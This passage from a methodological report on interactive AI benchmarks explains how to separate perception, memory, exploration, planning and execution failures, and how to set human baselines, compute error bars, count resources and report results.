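These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also predates most of the interactive benchmarks discussed so far and leaves out those that companies released without peer review. But planning, world modelling and updating are the kind of composite, contested abilities that the review found benchmarks measure badly.

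### Seven reasons an episode can fail

Suppose an agent runs out of steps on level 2 of ls20, the game with the key. Any of these faults could be the reason:

| Possible cause | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent misread the shape of the key | Describe the screen accurately in text |
| Memory | It forgot what it had learned on level 1 | Supply a complete, accurate record |
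| Exploration | It never touched the object that refills the step counter | Replay the observations of an agent that did |
| Wrong model | It touched the object but drew the wrong rule from what happened | Supply the rules |
| Failure to update | It kept following a rule that no longer worked | Change a rule midway, and compare the agent with one that starts under the new rule |
| Planning | It knew the rules but chose too long a route | Supply the plan |
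| Execution | It chose a good route but pressed a wrong key | Supply the plan and check whether it still fails |

Supplying the rules has had the largest effect. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. Most screens are a single line of characters, and players have to discover facts such as that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games by itself and 69 when given a short description of the rules, with no advice on strategy. It could evidently plan and carry out its moves well enough for nearly every game, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules.

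Extra text in a prompt might help for other reasons, such as by encouraging a model to be careful. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, checked for this with puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Some runs got the rules, while others got general advice of the same length. The scores are RHAE over the first five levels:

| | No extra text | General advice | Rules |
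|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 needed little beyond the rules to succeed. Qwen, a much smaller model, still failed when it had them, so it must have had some other problem. It may also be bad at discovering rules, because an agent with two weaknesses may gain almost nothing when a tester fixes only one.

### Replaying someone else's experiments

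An agent that does better when given the rules may have chosen its experiments badly or drawn wrong conclusions from good ones. To separate these failures, a tester can give one agent the observations that another collected, a control that the story puzzles lacked. Psychologists call this a yoked control.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked people to work out which of four objects switch on a machine, and whether the machine needs all of those objects or just one. A group of 102 people chose their own tests, and each person in a second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. In the harder version, where the machine needs all the right objects at once, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified those objects exactly, compared with 45% of the observers.

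The two groups saw the same evidence, so the evidence alone can't explain the difference, which is about two and a half standard errors. Perhaps the people who chose the tests used them to answer questions they already had in mind. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% found the right objects. Thinking up experiments was therefore not enough, though the mismatched results may also have confused them.

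Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models, but these all chose their own tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing helps a model. Two related studies also leave this question open. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies the yoked design to two copies of one language model, but tests how control over past rewards affects later learning. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents did much worse when they could watch a system but not intervene in it. However, they watched the system running undisturbed, not a replay of another agent's interventions, so the result is evidence that interventions help, but not that agents benefit from choosing them.

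### Controls for perception, memory and planning

To test perception, Ning and colleagues replaced their text version of the board with the raw 64 by 64 grid. Opus 5's score on the private games hardly changed (30.6 to 30.3), but the older Opus 4.8's fell from 22.8 to 11.0 and Kimi K3's from 24.6 to 8.7. Those two models' scores on the raw grid therefore partly measure how well they can read it.

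Battleday and colleagues did something similar with ARC-AGI-3, translating five of its games into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took. It had scored 0.40% on the benchmark itself. Five games is a very small sample, and a translation can reveal which features of the screen matter. Their harness also carried the model's reasoning over from turn to turn, which ARC Prize's had not done. Still, the result makes it hard to read the 0.40% as a measure of exploration or planning.

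*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of help for Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters in three small games where a program can calculate the best move. The models received the next step of a perfect plan, the exact current state, or a history cut down to that state. The cut-down history helped most in editing a list, the current state in searching a tree, and the next step in crossing a grid. Cutting the history helped the two smaller models but hurt the two larger ones. So whatever limits one model in one game may not limit another model, or the same model in another game.

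Planning can fail even when the model of the world is right. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that entered an ARC-AGI-3 level with a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded transitions. Without a planner, the agent took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the full system. If the human baseline were 65 actions, removing the planner would lower the level score from 100% to 8% without changing what the agent knew about the game. In a similar case from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent assigning guests to rooms had noted that actors may not be next to scholars, but it placed guests greedily and left no safe room for the last actor.

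Another way to separate the two is to give the agent a simulator to consult before it acts, as in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). If the simulator is accurate and the agent still chooses badly, the agent's own model of the world can't be the only problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests execution with a running-total task that supplies both the plan and the knowledge. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both.

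### What the controls can't separate

Controls that help an agent with one ability can also make up for weaknesses in others. An agent given the plan no longer has to explore or work out the rules, so its gain might reflect a weakness in exploration, rule learning or planning. *SCOPER* (2026) reports that telling agents in a physical setting whether their last action had worked raised their success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points, while giving them the true state of every visible object raised the rates by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. According to the paper, this doesn't rank the underlying abilities, because the two kinds of help differ in how much information they provide and how directly it bears on the task. Testers can reduce the problem by starting with the smallest amount of help and adding to it.

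One failed run may contain several errors, so *ProbeAgent* (2026) records each separately. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that a successful run can still not show which of several competing explanations is correct.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) instead compares each stage of a navigation agent's work with the output of an expert system. This avoids rerunning the task with different kinds of help. But it measures planning by how closely the agent's route matches the expert's, so an equally good route through other rooms would count as an error.

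### Which humans, and under what conditions

"Human level" can mean very different things. ARC-AGI-3's baseline comes only from people who completed a level, and AutumnBench uses the 80th percentile of human performance on each problem. Ning and colleagues use the average of successful plays by members of their own team, who didn't know the rules of each game but may have known what sort of rules to expect.

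Battleday and colleagues report that humans beat all 70 of their games, meaning that at least one person won each game on a first attempt. They recruited players partly through puzzle-solving communities and encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. The best single model, Opus 5, won 50 games, but comparing 50 with 70 sets one model against the best results from a whole group of people. Taking the best model for each game gives 57 wins, which is a fairer comparison. How many games a typical player would win is unknown, because Battleday and colleagues tested people only to confirm that humans could win each game.

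The machine experiment is a good example of how much the choice matters. These are results from its harder version, for finding both the right objects and the right rule:

| | Solved | Average tests when solved |
|---|---|---|
| All people who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| People classed as top performers | 6 of 6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |

GPT-5 solved the problem more often than people did. It used slightly fewer tests than the average person who solved it, but more than the top performers. o4-mini was the most efficient by the last column alone, but it failed three times out of four and may have succeeded mostly when its first few tests happened to be informative. Averages over successes should always be reported with the success rate.

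Practice, time and pay matter too. An agent that has trained on thousands of similar games has had more practice than someone seeing the format for the first time. A person who gives up after 20 minutes might have succeeded in an hour, and a participant paid a flat fee has a reason to rush. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has requirements that would suit games just as well. It asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers must also justify summarising the human results with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one used for the model.

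### How much 55 environments can show

If an agent's scores on 55 environments have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error of its average is

0.40 / √55 ≈ 0.054.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, about plus or minus 11 points. An average of 60% would be compatible with anything from 49% to 71% on environments of the same kind. Halving the interval would take 220 environments. The calculation treats the 55 environments as a random sample of the kind being studied, which is optimistic when designers have picked them by hand. This source of error affects claims about planning in general, but can be ignored if only these 55 environments are of interest.

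Repeated runs help less than one might expect. If *σ*_b is the spread between environments, *σ*_w is the spread between runs in the same environment, and the agent plays each of *n* environments *k* times, then

SE = √( *σ*_b²/*n* + *σ*_w²/(*nk*) ).

Suppose *σ*_b is 0.35 and *σ*_w is 0.19, so single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.40. Running each environment five times instead of once lowers the standard error from 0.054 to 0.049, and even infinitely many runs would leave it at 0.047. Repeats are mainly useful for showing how reliable the agent is in each environment. Rodionov found that results on the same games can vary substantially from run to run.

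Readers also need to check which kind of spread an error bar describes. Ning and colleagues report a score of 36.4 ± 3.7 for Claude Fable 5, where 3.7 is the standard deviation across five repeats of the same 17 games. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on only 17 games.

Two agents usually play the same environments, and a paired comparison makes use of this. Instead of comparing two averages, the tester calculates the difference between the agents' scores in each environment:

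SE = √( Var(*s*_A − *s*_B) / *n* ).

If both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 and are uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 15 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, because the same games are hard for both agents, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 7 points. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would be inconclusive in the first case and fairly solid in the second, so judging it requires the game-by-game scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects the formula for these intervals to a method for comparing more than two models at once.

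### Steps are not independent samples

An agent that takes 400 steps in each of 55 environments produces 22,000 steps. Treating them as independent observations would make the standard error 20 times too small. One wrong belief can spoil hundreds of steps in a row, as it did for the vending agents that thought their goods had arrived.

The same applies to repeated attempts from one starting point. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained an agent to play Pac-Man from a text description of the maze. One batch of training contained 132 attempts at the hardest stage, but these began from only 11 saved positions, with 12 attempts each. If the correlation between attempts from the same position is ρ, the effective number of independent attempts is

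132 / (1 + 11ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 20. The 11 positions came from two mazes, so the real figure may be lower.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions providing less evidence than independent ones. Another solution is to resample whole groups of related tasks. One experiment in *Software World Models* (2026) uses 40 tasks from seven simulated worlds, so the paper estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing seven worlds at random with replacement, including all the tasks from each world drawn. In an interactive test, the right group to resample is usually the environment, or the family of environments if several share their rules.

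### Actions, tokens, money and time

Suppose one agent wins a game in 40 actions after generating two million tokens of reasoning, and another wins in 120 actions with 200,000 tokens. The first agent is better if each action spends a customer's money or might break something, but the second is better for searching an archive, where a wasted query does no harm.

The resources an agent uses can be measured in actions, tokens, money or time, and each measure has a weakness. A count of actions leaves out thinking, so in ARC-AGI-3 the agent in *Memento 3* (2026) can build and run its own model of a game without lowering its score. Tokens are hard to compare between models because companies divide text into tokens differently. Prices change, and the time a run takes depends partly on how busy the company's computers are. It is safest to report all four and choose the main one to suit the claim.

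The choice also affects how agents should explore. ARC-AGI-3 counts every experiment against the agent's score. Battleday and colleagues don't score efficiency, and many of their games include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up the level's steps. An agent that runs many careful experiments might do well on their games and badly on ARC-AGI-3, even if it learns the rules equally well in both.

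### Runs that end early

Most tests stop an agent at some limit, and the limit can determine the result. Suppose agent A solves half its tasks within 100 actions and no more after that, while agent B solves a fifth within 100 actions and four-fifths within 1,000. Agent A scores higher at a limit of 100 actions, but agent B does at 1,000. A graph of success rate against the action limit would show both results.

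Battleday and colleagues count a run as a loss if it reaches its spending or time limit. The spending limit was $200 for most runs but $100 for GPT-5.5, and several open models had a 12-hour limit instead. Some runs may therefore have lost only because they ran out of money or time.

Each game in Ning and colleagues' puzzles has 20 levels, and a run ends at the first level the agent can't solve. Claude Fable 5 solved 414 of 1,700 levels, or 24%. Each of its 83 unfinished runs includes at most one failed level, so of the 1,286 levels Fable didn't solve, it never reached at least 1,200. The 24% is weak evidence of how it would have done on those.

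The ranking also depends on how many levels the score includes. Over the first five levels, Fable 5 scored 36.4 and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 29.8. Over all 20, Fable scored 8.3 and Astra Pro scored 12.8, and Astra Pro finished ten games while Fable finished two. The early levels mostly teach the rules, while the later ones need longer and more careful planning, so the two scores support claims about different abilities.

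### Whether scores predict anything else

If two tests both measure planning, their rankings of models should agree more with each other than with rankings from tests of other capabilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for this pattern in 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. In some cases, sharing a format affected agreement more than sharing a subject. All 56 benchmarks were single-turn, but interactive tests could easily have the same problem. A planning game should agree more with a planning test in another format than with a memory game that runs on the same software.

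A harder test is whether scores predict success in new environments. Wang and colleagues' Pac-Man agent succeeded in 77 of 96 attempts on eight mazes it had not trained on. It failed all 96 attempts on the next stage, where the mazes were larger, had a different layout and contained 192 pellets instead of 118. Its success rate predicted how well it would do on new mazes of the same kind, but not on the larger ones.

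The benefits of a harness called Prime Agent transfer unevenly between tests, perhaps because it lets a model run code. It scored about 95% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. It raised Opus 5's score on Ning and colleagues' grid puzzles from 30.6 to 68.1, but did no better than the basic harness on Battleday and colleagues' 20 hardest text games. When Ning and colleagues counted only the puzzle levels that Opus 5 had solved without using code to find the moves, the score was 4.4. Using a program to search through paths suits grid puzzles but may help little in working out strange rules from a line of text.

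After Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of their puzzles, its average score on four outside tests of rule discovery and experimentation rose by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2). The gain is small, but it suggests that the puzzles exercise something that other tests of discovery also measure.

To test whether scores predict real work, researchers would have to record agents' static and interactive scores, then give the same agents real tasks, with graders who don't know which agent did what. They would then check whether adding the interactive score improves predictions based on the static score alone. The agents should also be of similar overall strength, because differences in strength made the comparison of models from 2019 to 2025 misleading.

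Such a study would need a fair number of agents, because with ten, a correlation of 0.5 between score and work performance has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, and with 30 the interval is still about 0.2 to 0.7. The evidence so far is much weaker than such a study would provide. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and the agents that made money in Vending-Bench's simulation have mostly lost money in real businesses.

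### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a claim based on an interactive score:

- the exact ability claimed, and the results of any controls that rule out other explanations;
- the model version, prompt, harness and reasoning setting, including what the agent remembers between turns;
- how the designers chose the environments, and what practice the agent had on similar ones;
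- the score for each environment, the number of runs, and an interval that treats related runs as related;
- actions, tokens, money and time, with every limit and the number of runs that hit it;
- who the human players were, their practice, time and pay, and how many of them failed;
- trajectories, or a sample of them if the environments have to stay secret;
- any evidence that the score predicts performance on something else.
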